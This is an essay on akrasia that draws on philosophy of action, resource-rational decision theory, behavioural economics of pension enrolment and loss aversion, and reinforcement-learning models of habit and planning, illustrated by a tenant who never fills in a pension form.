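# Akrasia as rational action by computationally bounded subagents

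## What akrasia is and what bounded subagents add to the account

Akrasia is intentionally doing one thing while judging that another available option would be better. The word is Greek for a lack of mastery, and philosophers have argued since Plato about whether akrasia is possible. One family of explanations treats a person as made of parts that each choose sensibly given limited computation, while the person as a whole does what she judges to be worse.

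A tenant has paid her rent on time every month for nine years, even when she had to sell her bicycle to do it. Her employer has offered to pay a large contribution into her pension, and she only has to fill in a four-page form to get it. The form has been in a kitchen drawer for most of those nine years. She knows roughly what the contribution is worth. If a friend asks, she says without hesitation that it would be better to fill in the form tonight, but then she watches a film instead.

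Laziness explains this poorly, because the same woman goes to a good deal of trouble over the rent. Ignorance also explains it poorly, because she can name the sum she is losing. An explanation has to account for why she acts reliably when a loss threatens but fails to act when a large gain is on offer.

Most philosophers now start from Donald Davidson's 1970 definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) reports it, a person acts akratically in doing *b* if she does *b* intentionally, believes that an alternative *a* is open to her, and judges that doing *a* would be better, all things considered. Her "better judgement" is her verdict about which option is better, and it may be mistaken.

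The definition requires an action, so the akratic act here is watching the film, and leaving the form blank is a consequence. On evenings when the tenant never thinks of the form, she does nothing akratic. A more passive kind of failure has an old name, accidie. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, describes a depressed man who knows that he can go to work and support his family but stays in bed, doing nothing else that he thinks worthwhile. Some of the tenant's evenings may be like that. It is harder for a theory to explain the evenings when she is cheerful, the form is on the table and she picks the film.

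### Neighbouring failures

Perhaps the tenant changes her mind, deciding at eight o'clock that the film is the better use of the evening and returning to her old view at midnight. If so, she was fickle rather than akratic, because her action matched her judgement at the time. Tappolet, in *Weakness of Will*, notes that the strict notion of akrasia excludes such cases by requiring the judgement and the action to coincide in time.

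It is fair to ask how anyone could tell the difference from outside. Tenenbaum's answer uses a divorce lawyer who, having resisted the temptation many times, tells a client's secrets at a party and regrets it at once. To say that the lawyer had a change of mind, we must suppose that the lawyer dropped a well-grounded judgement for reasons known to be bad, with no new information, and took it up again minutes later. That would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and a more complicated story. The tenant would have to have done it hundreds of times. (Models in which preferences reverse as a reward draws near do predict repeated reversals of this kind, and on those models a good part of what looks like akrasia is change of mind after all.)

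The tenant does not seem to act under compulsion either. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that in every apparent case of akrasia, the person either cannot do otherwise or does not sincerely hold the judgement. Against him, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites J. L. Austin, who imagined himself calmly taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner, perhaps against his principles. The tenant is calm too, and she fills in tax forms when there is a penalty for not doing so, which is decent evidence that she could fill in this form. Gary Watson, whose view Tappolet discusses, would still object. He thinks that a weak person can no more resist her desire than a compulsive person can, and that the difference is that the weak person could have resisted if she had developed normal powers of self-control. If he is right, the tenant is blameworthy but not free, and strict akrasia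 does not occur.

The last related concept is the easiest to mistake for akrasia, because many writers call both "weakness of will". In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton (2003) defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in the face of the desires it was meant to defeat. A resolution is an intention formed partly to resist desires that a person expects to have later. On this definition, a man who accepts every argument for giving up meat, has never intended to give it up, and admits the inconsistency without embarrassment is akratic but not weak-willed.

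Either failure can also occur without the other. If the tenant resolves on Monday to do the form on Sunday, but on Sunday talks herself into believing that next month would be better, she is weak-willed but not akratic. She would be akratic but not weak-willed if she had never resolved anything and just kept watching films. Tenenbaum doubts that Holton has found a separate kind of irrationality, since it can be sensible to drop an ill-considered resolution. The models examined here concern a conflict between action and present judgement, so broken resolutions are relevant only where they help explain that conflict.

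### Davidson's three principles

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that akrasia happens. He claims that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will carry on with the worse one. Holton (2009), in *Akrasia*, summarises the reasoning in a companion passage of the *Meno*: bad things make a person miserable, and nobody does what he believes will make him miserable. Plato later moved away from this picture and compared the psyche to a chariot with several parts, so explaining inner conflict by dividing the mind is about as old as the problem.

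Davidson's contribution was to show why the denial tempts people who have never read Plato. He isolated three principles, each of which looks true:

- **P1.** If a person wants to do *x* more than she wants to do *y*, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do *x* if she does either of them intentionally.
- **P2.** If a person judges that it would be better to do *x* than *y*, then she wants to do *x* more than she wants to do *y*.
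- **P3.** There are akratic actions.

The tenant judges filling in the form better than watching the film, so by P2 she wants to fill in the form more. By P1 she will then fill it in, if she intentionally does either. But she intentionally watches the film. If P1 and P2 hold without exception, such an action is impossible and P3 is false.

Davidson kept all three by distinguishing two kinds of judgement that "judges better" could refer to. The tenant can judge conditionally that the form is better in the light of all the considerations she has, or unconditionally that it is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Hercule Poirot, who can observe that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. Likewise, the tenant can hold that everything she knows favours the form without ever concluding that the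 form is better. Instead, she moves from a smaller set of considerations (she is tired, the film is good) to the unconditional judgement that the film is better. For Davidson that judgement amounts to an intention, and she acts on it. The contradiction disappears because P2 covers unconditional judgements and P3 covers conditional ones.

According to Davidson, she has still made a mistake, because she violated what he called the principle of continence, that a person should perform the action she judges best on the basis of all available relevant reasons. He considered this a requirement of rationality but not of logic, since her two judgements do not contradict each other.

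But some people seem to reach the unconditional judgement and still act against it. Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who is feeling low, has drunk much of a bottle of wine, and has to be up early. When asked how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Nothing in his reply suggests that he is stuck at Poirot's stage. The tenant could say the same about her form, and Davidson would have to tell her that she is wrong about her own mind. Most later philosophers have found that hard to accept.

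### From a divided mind to subagents

Davidson returned to irrationality in 1982 with a different proposal. As Marcia Cavell describes it in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a mental state can sometimes cause another without being a reason for it, and to make sense of this we should think of the mind as containing several semi-independent structures of beliefs, desires, emotions and memories.

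In Davidson's example, I want you to come into my garden, so I grow a beautiful flower there. You see it, crave a closer look and come in. My wish caused your craving but was not a reason for it. This is not puzzling, because the cause was in my mind and the effect was in yours. Davidson suggested that something similar happens within one mind when a desire produces an action that the person's reasons, taken together, do not support.

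Henden (2004), in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, rejects the inference. He argues that my wish failed to be your reason because it worked indirectly, through the flower. An akratic desire can also work indirectly, by leading the person to ignore the principle of continence, and this requires a longer causal chain but no second compartment. This seems right as a reply to the argument from the garden. It shows that akrasia alone does not prove that the mind has parts, but leaves open whether the mind has parts for some other reason and whether they produce akrasia.

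Henden distinguishes three views of how substantial a part of the mind has to be. In the one he thinks is closest to Davidson's, a part is whatever cluster of beliefs and desires causes the irrational act, and it may last only as long as the act does. For Sebastian Gardner, parts are lasting structures organised around a goal. For David Pears, they are little agents that can plan and manipulate the rest of the mind.

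The models in this literature need a notion of a subagent close to Gardner's and weaker than Pears's. At minimum, a subagent is a component of a mind that has its own estimates of how good or bad actions would be and its own priorities among outcomes, and that can push behaviour towards or away from an action. It has to last long enough for its estimates to matter more than once. It need not be conscious, use language, have a plan, or be aware of other parts. A running average of how past evenings on the sofa turned out would qualify if it updates separately from the tenant's beliefs about pensions and can tip her towards the sofa.

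Davidson's puzzle changes when the parts are this thin. In the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, the philosopher Julia Haas proposes that a person tries to do what a given decision system values most only when that system controls action. She also assumes that considered judgement comes from one system, the deliberative one. Akrasia then occurs whenever another system has control. In Davidson's terms, P2 fails for the person as a whole, since a person's verdict and strongest motivation can belong to different components. Sam's remark is no longer a problem, because he can judge unconditionally and still act against his judgement.

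If a component that takes no account of the tenant's verdict moves her to the sofa, it is unclear in what sense *she* watches the film freely and intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this worry about every account that loosens the tie between judgement and motive, since the akratic person starts to look like the victim of an alien force, and akrasia like compulsion. A subagent theorist can answer that the part favouring the sofa is as much hers as the deliberating part, and that she could resist its push, as she would if the form were due tomorrow. That answer seems reasonable for the tenant, but it is less clear that it works for an addict.

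Zina Ward, another contributor to the Brains Blog discussion, raises a different caution, that a view of this kind "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on". Anyone can invent a part for each thing a person does. A partition is justified only if there is independent evidence for the parts, or if a few of them, fixed in advance, predict a pattern such as the tenant's.

### What limited computation adds

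Every agent with a body has limited time, memory and processing speed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites a classic estimate that people hold roughly seven items in short-term memory, and a later estimate of perhaps only four. It also uses an example from Christopher Cherniak to show how quickly a simple-sounding task becomes impractical. A person with 140 logically independent beliefs wants to check them for consistency by running through every combination of true and false. There are 2<sup>140</sup> combinations, and a very fast computer would need about 20 billion years to check them all.

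If thinking is costly, the best way to decide is often not to work everything out. The theory of resource rationality makes this precise. Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, state it as follows, crediting Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths. The heuristic (decision method) that a person with brain *B* should use in environment *E* is

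$$h^{\star} = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RR}(h, E, B)]$$

with $H_B$ standing for all the heuristics that this brain can carry out. The resource rationality of any one heuristic is

$$\mathrm{RR}(h, E, B) = \mathbb{E}_{P(\text{result}\mid s_0, h, E, B)}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}(t_h, \rho) \mid h, s_0, B, E].$$

The first term is the expected utility *u* of the result of using the heuristic in situation $s_0$. The second is the expected loss of utility from tying up mental resources *ρ* for the time $t_h$ that the heuristic takes. The heuristic to choose is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting that loss.

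Suppose that in a year the tenant's post contains threats worth £10,000 to avert and opportunities worth £3,000 to take. Thinking every letter through would secure the full £13,000 but take 100 hours, which at £40 an hour costs £4,000 and leaves £9,000. Skimming for threats and ignoring the rest would secure only the £10,000 but take 5 hours, which costs £200 and leaves £9,800. Skimming therefore leaves the tenant £800 better off, even though it misses every opportunity.

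A third method might skim for threats and unusually large sums, take 10 hours and catch £2,500 of the opportunities. It would leave £12,100, more than either of the other two methods. So whether the tenant's habit is resource-rational depends on whether $H_B$ includes the third method, that is, whether her brain can run it. This is the approach's main weakness, because a theorist who may trim the set of feasible methods, or raise the cost of thinking, after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour come out optimal. The claim that a habit is resource-rational has content only when someone fixes the set and the costs on grounds other than the behaviour itself.

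Bounded computation alone explains neglect and error, but not akrasia. A tenant who skims for threats and never works out what the form is worth makes an understandable omission, but she is not acting against her own judgement. The tenant in the example has already reached her judgement, so the effort of computing it cannot explain why she ignores it.

Dividing the agent into subagents does not explain much more by itself. Subagents that could compute without limit would reach the same answer if they shared the same ends, so they could conflict only if their ends differed. Computational limits make conflict possible even when the ends are shared, because each subagent relies on its own easily computed summary of the evidence, and a careful calculation by one does not automatically correct the summaries held by the others. The tenant can know what the form is worth while the subagent that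 decides how she spends her evening uses an estimate that was never updated with this knowledge.

The thesis examined here is that in akrasia each part of the person does well by its own estimates, within its computational limits, yet the person acts against their considered judgement.

### Rational parts, rational arrangements, rational people

Sentences such as "akrasia is rational, given bounded computation" run together three claims that need different evidence.

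One claim is that a single subagent's estimates, and the way it pushes on behavior, are about as good as they could be given what it has had the chance to learn and the computation available to it. Testing this means comparing the subagent with the best that any process could do with the same inputs. For example, a subagent that has been through one very costly episode of rent arrears but has no experience with pensions may be well calibrated about everything it has experienced.

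Another claim is that the division into parts, together with the rule that decides which part governs behaviour, does better overall than other arrangements the same brain could run. Good parts do not guarantee a good arrangement. Singhi and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated agents, though their case is an agent with a manager and applies only by extension to a person managing herself. The agents run a farm and look just one step ahead, a procedure that had best described the largest share of human players in earlier work. The farm contains a variable, Crowding, that grows exponentially unless it is brought down early. When the agents pursued the final goal directly, they averaged 0.069 on a score of goal achievement. When the researchers first gave them an intermediate goal, which included bringing Crowding to zero, they averaged 0.696. The agents used the same procedure in both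 conditions, so the tenfold difference came from the intermediate goal.

The remaining claim is that the tenant acts rationally when she sits down to the film this Thursday while judging that she should be filling in the form. Even an excellent arrangement of her parts does not establish this, because the formula scores a method by its expected result, and the method with the best expected result will still misfire on some Thursdays. By Davidson's principle of continence, she is irrational on those evenings however well her mind is designed. Some philosophers reject the principle, arguing that a person's better judgement can be a poor guide to what she has reason to do, but that argument is about her reasons and does not follow from any fact about her parts. Someone could consistently hold that every part of the tenant is working well, that no feasible rearrangement would serve her better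 over a lifetime, and that she is being irrational tonight.

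## Which harms people avoid and which benefits they neglect

Economists have found real employees who closely resemble the invented tenant with the pension form. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a pension account in which the employer matches what the employee pays in from her salary, up to a threshold. An employee who pays in less than the threshold gives up part of the match. Usually she could defend this, because she may not be able to withdraw the money for years, and she loses the match if she leaves the job before it "vests" (becomes hers to keep).

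In *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011) studied employees who had no such defence. They were people over 59½ at seven companies who qualified for a match, whose match had vested, and who could withdraw money for any reason without a penalty. They could contribute a dollar, collect the match and withdraw their dollar. Contributing less than the threshold was a dominated choice because contributing more would have left them with more money for only the trouble of arranging it. At the average firm, 36% of these employees contributed less than the threshold, and they lost an average of 1.6% of their annual pay, or $507.

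Some of them may not have known about the money, so the researchers also ran a survey that explained it. Among those who completed the survey, contributions rose by 0.67% of income, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This result doesn't rule out a modest effect, but a plain explanation should have raised contributions more if ignorance had been the main obstacle.

These figures are limited as evidence about akrasia. Nearly two thirds of the employees collected the full match, and nobody asked the others what they judged best. An employee who read the explanation and decided that $507 was not worth the bother is not akratic. The study shows that some employees neglected a benefit, but not how much of that neglect was akrasia.

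The effort of changing a pension contribution might explain a good deal of this behaviour. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which making a change costs the equivalent of $250. That cost, combined with slow vesting, frequent job changes and accounts that are hard to withdraw from, is enough to explain why new employees are slow to join a pension plan. On this explanation, joining is not yet worth the effort for them. The explanation works much less well for the employees over 59½, whose match had vested, who could withdraw their money, and who on average stood to lose twice that cost in a year.

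### What happens when doing nothing secures the benefit

Under automatic enrolment, an employee joins the pension plan unless she opts out. Britain began to introduce it in 2012. Participation among eligible private-sector employees then rose from just over 40% to 89% in 2024, according to *Automatic enrolment*, by the Institute for Fiscal Studies. (The reform also obliged employers to provide a pension and pay into it, so the change of default does not account for the whole rise.)

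Automatic enrolment raises the contributions of people who would never have joined, but it also lowers those of people who would have chosen more than the default rate, as the Center for Retirement Research's *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?* points out. This fits poorly with the idea that people neglect benefits as such, because they seem to stay where they are whether or not that is good for them.

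The NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* charts enrollment among American workers who had to sign up for a retirement plan themselves. About 25% were in the plan after one month, 55% after two and 80% by the twentieth. Most of these workers delayed joining but did eventually join, and the tenant's nine years would put her among the slowest.

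The newest work has sharply cut the estimated benefits of automatic enrolment. Choi and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (the contribution rate rises each year unless the employee objects), or both between 2005 and 2011. The policies covered only new staff, so the researchers compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year of employment, as early studies did, suggested that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income on average. When the researchers included what happened later, the estimate fell to 0.6%. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% and escalation alone added 0.2%.

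The difference shrank for several reasons. Employees who had to sign up for themselves caught up over time. Many employees left before their match had vested, and departing employees cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. In a wider set of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first scheduled increase, and that share fell to 29% by the third. Nine firms is a small sample, and when the researchers assumed the higher acceptance rates seen at Vanguard, a large plan administrator, the estimate for escalation alone rose to 0.9% of income.

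People who opt out of an increase, or cash out a pension when they change jobs, are not passive. Some of them presumably never wanted to save as much as the default made them save, in which case their earlier failure to enrol was no failure by their own lights. Others may be giving in to money that is suddenly within reach. (There is a third group, since American employers may pay out balances below $1,000 when the departing employee gives no instructions. These people lose their savings plan by doing nothing, just as they gained it.)

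British evidence on automatic enrolment is somewhat more favourable. The government introduced the policy to about 160,000 small employers in a randomised order, which let Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024) isolate its effect in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*. Over the first 41 months, each additional month added £33 to £39 to the average enrolled employee's pension savings and £7 to their unsecured debt. Borrowing therefore offset about a fifth of the new saving. Loan defaults fell slightly, and there is little sign that the policy caused financial distress. At least some employees seem to have been able to afford a benefit they would otherwise have neglected.

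### How much more losses weigh than gains

The usual explanation for the other half of the tenant's behaviour, her care over the rent, is loss aversion. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their current position. A common form of the value function is

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

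where *x* is the change from the reference point. The exponent *α*, when below 1, makes each extra pound matter a little less than the one before. The coefficient *λ* is the weight on losses relative to equal gains, so a person is loss averse if *λ* is above 1. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, trace the best-known values, *λ* = 2.25 and *α* = 0.88, to a 1992 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman with 25 graduate students. With those values a gain of £100 scores about 58 and a loss of £100 about −129. Someone with this value function would turn down a coin flip that risked £100 unless she stood to win at least £251.

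*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient *λ* from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. But an earlier meta-analysis, which fitted one model to the raw data from 17 articles, found an average of only 1.31.

The disagreement is partly about method. Many experiments present a list of gambles in which the possible gain stays fixed and the possible loss grows. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, show how such a list can make people appear loss averse when they aren't. Suppose every gamble offers an even chance of winning $100, against losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. No loss is larger than the gain, and a participant who answers at random gets an average *λ*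 of 3.47. Their own studies used losses spread evenly around the gain and presented in random order. About half the participants accepted an even bet to win or lose $6, which suggests no loss aversion. Loss aversion appeared weakly for losses averaging $40 (*λ* = 1.16) and more clearly at $100 (*λ* = 1.54). The money was hypothetical, so these results should also be treated with some caution.

In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) used real payments and representative samples totalling 3,000 Americans. Around half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that could lose them money and were unfavourable on average. For example, 60% of one sample of 1,000 took an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, compared with 28% of a student sample. A general taste for gambling does not explain this, because only 39% of the same sample preferred an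 even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90. If this is right, researchers in much of the earlier literature wrongly generalised from students to everyone. Spektor, Kellen and colleagues (2024) add that in some studies loss aversion disappears or reverses when the context of the choice changes.

Losses seem to weigh somewhat more than gains on average, probably by a factor of less than two outside the laboratory, and more so when the stakes are large. Losing a home is a large loss, so loss aversion may well be part of why the tenant is careful about the rent.

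Loss aversion does much less to explain why people leave the form blank. If losses weigh 1.955 times as much as gains, as the meta-analytic figure suggests, and the trouble of filling in a form counts as a loss, an employee who stands to gain $507 should still fill it in unless the trouble is as bad for her as losing $259. Few people would rate an evening's paperwork as that bad. Theorists also have some freedom in choosing the reference point. If the employee regarded the employer's contribution as already hers, leaving the form blank would be a loss, and loss aversion would predict that she fills it in. A theorist therefore has to fix the reference point in advance, as with the effort of thinking. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) also argues that plain inertia explains some of the classic evidence for loss aversion about as well, such as people's reluctance to give up what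 they already have.

### Smokers, flood plains and lottery tickets

People do not always avoid harms or neglect benefits. Many smoke for decades knowing what it does to them, and many who live near rivers have no flood insurance. Both groups risk harms far worse than a few months of rent arrears. Lottery players go out of their way to pursue a benefit, and a poor one. Chapman and colleagues found that loss-tolerant people were more likely to report playing lotteries and scratch cards, so individual differences explain some of this, but they do not explain why the same person might buy a ticket every Saturday and never get round to her pension.

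The entries below compare the cases. They are rough and describe a typical instance of each, and those for vividness and social penalty are based on ordinary observation.

| | Paying rent | Claiming a pension match | Not smoking | Buying flood insurance | Buying a lottery ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When the main outcome arrives** | Within weeks | At retirement | Harm after decades, pleasure at once | Any year, or never | Within days |
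| **How certain it is** | Nearly certain | Nearly certain | Substantial risk | Unlikely | Extremely unlikely |
| **How vivid it is** | High | Low | Low on any one day | Low until a flood | High |
| **Social penalty for failing** | Strong | None | Varies | Little | None |
| **What doing nothing brings** | Arrears | No match | No harm, but craving | No cover | No prize, no cost |
| **Whether feedback arrives** | Quickly | Hardly ever | Late, and never for one cigarette | Rarely | Quickly |
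| **What people often do** | Pay | Delay | Smoke | Go without | Play |

Whether the outcome is a harm or a benefit is a poor predictor of the bottom row. Flood insurance guards against a harm, but its column looks much like the pension column, and people treat the two similarly. People almost always claim a benefit that resembles rent, such as a week's wages ready to collect.

The need to act has the best evidence behind it, because automatic enrolment changes what happens when a person does nothing and leaves most other things the same. But it cannot be the full explanation, because people also have to act to pay rent, buy a lottery ticket or light a cigarette. With both the pension form and the insurance policy, the person must start the action herself, and nothing pleasant or unpleasant happens that day to make her do it.

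*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that people respond too little to differences in probability. With the average values it reports, people would treat a 1% chance as if it were roughly 4% to 6%. That is consistent with people buying lottery tickets, but it also implies that they should be keen to insure against rare floods, and many are not.

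Feedback may explain why people treat an unlikely flood so differently from an unlikely jackpot. The experiments in that analysis told participants the odds. Imai and colleagues note that when people have to discover the odds by sampling, many studies find the reverse, with people giving rare events too little weight. A householder who has seen no flood in twenty years by a river has, in effect, sampled the odds twenty times without seeing the rare event. A lottery player knows there is a jackpot and sees somebody else win it. This explanation is an inference from laboratory gambles to decisions about houses.

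The remaining features are hard to separate. Rent is more immediate and vivid than a pension, other people enforce it more strictly, and it produces feedback sooner, so comparing the two cannot show which of these features matters most. An ideal test would change one feature at a time, for instance by adding a deadline to the pension form without changing what the pension is worth.

A model therefore has to reproduce a narrower pattern than the tenant's story first suggests. People reliably act to prevent a harm when it is near, likely and easy to picture, when somebody will hold them to account, and when past lapses had consequences that they noticed. They often neglect a benefit, even a large and certain one, when they must take the first step themselves, on no particular day, and don't find out afterwards what they missed. In the model, the same person should keep the benefit once she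 gets it by default. The model should also explain why telling her about the benefit changes so little, and why many people do sign up in the end. It should predict that people also fail to prevent harms that share the features of the pension form. To count as a model of akrasia, it has to produce the neglect on evenings when she has already judged that filling in the form would be better, a judgement that pension records don't capture.

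## Three decision systems that save computation in different ways

A model can meet that last requirement only if the tenant's judgement and her choice of how to spend the evening come from different processes. The best-developed candidates come from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from experience which actions bring reward. The value of an action is the total reward it is likely to bring in the long run. Nobody can compute this value exactly in realistic situations, so every practical method takes a shortcut, and different shortcuts fail in different circumstances. Julia Haas, who proposed that people do what the controlling decision system values most, bases her account of akrasia on three of these methods. She thinks the brain runs them side by side.

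### Model-based control

Model-based control means choosing by simulating consequences. The system takes in information about which situations follow which actions, and how rewarding those situations are. From this it builds a model of the world. When a choice comes up, it works forward from the present situation through the possible actions, what each would probably lead to, what the agent could do next, and so on, like a chess player thinking ahead. The value of an action *a* in situation *s* is

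$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$, and the maximum reflects the assumption that the agent will choose well once it gets there. At the end of each branch, the value is just the reward waiting there.

Suppose the tenant thinks there is an 80% chance that her employer will accept the form, and that acceptance would be worth 12.5 to her on some scale. Filling in the form is then worth 10. If a colleague mentions that the scheme closed last week, the value drops to zero immediately, without her having to fill in the form and be refused. This flexibility is the main advantage of model-based control. Model-based control also makes good use of scarce experience, since one new fact changes the value of every plan that depends on it.

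The drawback is the amount of computation. With *b* options at each step, looking *d* steps ahead means considering $b^d$ paths. In her doctoral dissertation, *Weakness of Will: A Case Study for Moral Philosophy and the Cognitive Neurosciences* (2014), Haas borrows an illustration from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who puts the number of available moves in chess at around 30. That makes 900 paths after two moves, 810,000 after four and 729 million after six. A real planner therefore stops early, skips branches or uses rough guesses, and each of these adds error. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4, the total error in a four-step plan has a standard deviation of 8. The planner may also have the wrong model, which careful searching won't fix.

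### Model-free control

Model-free control avoids the search by storing a single number for each familiar action or situation, and updating that number after each experience:

$$V \leftarrow V+\alpha(r-V)$$

*V* is the stored value, *r* is the reward received, and *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The prediction error, *r* − *V*, is positive when the reward is higher than expected and negative when it is lower. The system chooses by looking up the stored values and favouring the action with the highest one.

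Haas's example is Jim, who always orders the beef bourguignon at a French restaurant. Suppose the dish has a stored value of 8, his second choice has a stored value of 5.5, and the learning rate is 0.2. One day the cooking gets worse, and the beef is now worth only 2. Its stored value falls to 6.8 after one bad meal, 5.84 after two, and 5.07 after three, so Jim switches only after the third. Even if he had read on the door that the chef had left, the formula couldn't use that information. The stored number also doesn't record what the reward was, so it can't change when Jim stops liking beef.

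When a reward comes at the end of several steps, the system replaces *r* with the immediate reward plus the stored value of the next situation. Over many repetitions, the reward changes the stored values of earlier and earlier steps, back to the first. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, note that this kind of learning accounts well for the activity of dopamine neurons, whose response shifts from a reward to whatever reliably predicts it.

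This explains part of the pattern in the pension data. Telling a person about an employer's match changes her model of the world but not her stored values, which change only when she acts and experiences the result. The tenant has never filled in the form and seen her pension grow as a result. Even if she filled it in, the reward would come decades later, and without repetition the form would not gain stored value from it. But she has watched hundreds of films and enjoyed most of them the same evening.

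Her rent payments are harder to explain as a habit. Paying every month could become habitual, but in the month when the rent was hardest to pay, she sold a bicycle to cover it. She had presumably never done that before, so she had no stored value for it and must have planned.

### Pavlovian control

Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food, but they did not have to learn to salivate. Pavlovian control relies on built-in responses like this one, mainly approaching whatever signals reward and withdrawing from whatever signals threat. It uses a cue to estimate how good or bad the situation is, without considering what the animal might do about it, and produces the matching response. The animal therefore doesn't have to learn which action to take, which is useful when a single mistake could be fatal.

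This system fails when its built-in response is the wrong one. Haas's dissertation cites experiments in which pigeons kept pecking at a switch although pecking it always deprived them of food, and chicks kept approaching a food dispenser although approaching it meant they got nothing. Apparently, a fair amount of trial and error in the laboratory did not change these responses.

People have a milder version of the same problem. In an experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues, described in Haas's dissertation, participants learned to sort mushrooms on a screen by moving a cursor towards them or away from them, gaining or losing 20 cents each time. They also learned that some abstract images predicted gains and others losses. The researchers then put those images behind the mushrooms. Although the images had nothing to do with the mushrooms, an image that predicted gains made participants less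 likely to withdraw, even when withdrawing would earn them money, and an image that predicted losses made them less likely to approach.

### How devaluation separates habits from plans

A rat that presses a lever for food might be planning or acting from habit, and the pressing looks the same either way. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, which would make the pressing a habit. Edward Tolman thought that the animal learns what its action leads to, which would let it plan. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe two tests that distinguish these theories. Experimenters can make the food unattractive, or they can change the setup so that pressing no longer produces it. If Tolman is right, the rat should press less in both cases.

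Daw and colleagues summarise the classic version of the first test. Experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. Away from the lever, they lower the value of the pellets by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. They then return the lever but deliver no food. If they did deliver food, a rat could stop pressing because it had tasted the now unpleasant pellet and updated a stored value. A rat that presses less before tasting anything must have connected the lever with that particular food.

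When rats no longer want a food, those with moderate training press less for it, while those with extensive training keep pressing. However, extensively trained rats remain sensitive to devaluation when they can choose between two actions that produce different foods. The last step, going to the food tray, also remains sensitive after extensive training, although there is less evidence for this.

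Brain lesions also separate the two kinds of behaviour. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but never develop the habit, however much training they get. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, act habitually even after only moderate training. Each kind of control can therefore remain when the other is lost, which suggests that separate processes produce them.

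### Which system governs

If the brain has several ways of valuing actions, it needs a way to settle disagreements between them, which researchers call arbitration. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain tracks how uncertain each system's estimate is and relies on the more certain one. Uncertainty here means not knowing an action's true value. A lottery ticket with known odds is risky, but an agent can be quite certain what it is worth on average.

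Suppose deliberation estimates the value of filling in the form at 10, with a standard deviation of 8 because the plan has several steps and the tenant has never tried it. Habit estimates the value of watching the film at 4, with a standard deviation of 1. If the more certain system governs the whole choice, the tenant watches the film, even though the form has a much higher estimated value.

That is the simplest version of the idea, and roughly the one Haas uses. In Daw and colleagues' original model, both systems assign values to both actions, and arbitration happens separately for each action. This slight difference affects what the model implies about akrasia. Here is one way to fill in the missing numbers, with standard deviations in brackets.

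| | Filling in the form | Watching the film |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberation** | 10 (8) | 3 (5) |
| **Habit** | 1 (2) | 4 (1) |

Habit's estimates are more certain for both actions, so the form gets a value of 1 and the film a value of 4. The model then chooses at random, with the probability of each action proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where *Q* is the action's value and *β* controls how strongly the choice favours the higher value. With *β* = 1 the tenant watches the film on about 95% of evenings. With *β* = 3 she fills in the form on about one evening in 8,000, which is closer to her actual record. This randomness helps explain why many people eventually sign up for a pension without learning anything new.

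But suppose habit's standard deviation for the form is 12 rather than 2, because she has never filled in a pension form. Deliberation's estimate for the form is now more certain than habit's, so deliberation supplies the value of 10, while habit still supplies 4 for the film. She will almost certainly fill in the form. The model therefore produces akrasia only if habit's estimate for the form is wrong but has a low standard deviation. That could happen if the stored value comes from forms in general, most of which were tedious and led to nothing, but it isn't obvious that it comes from them.

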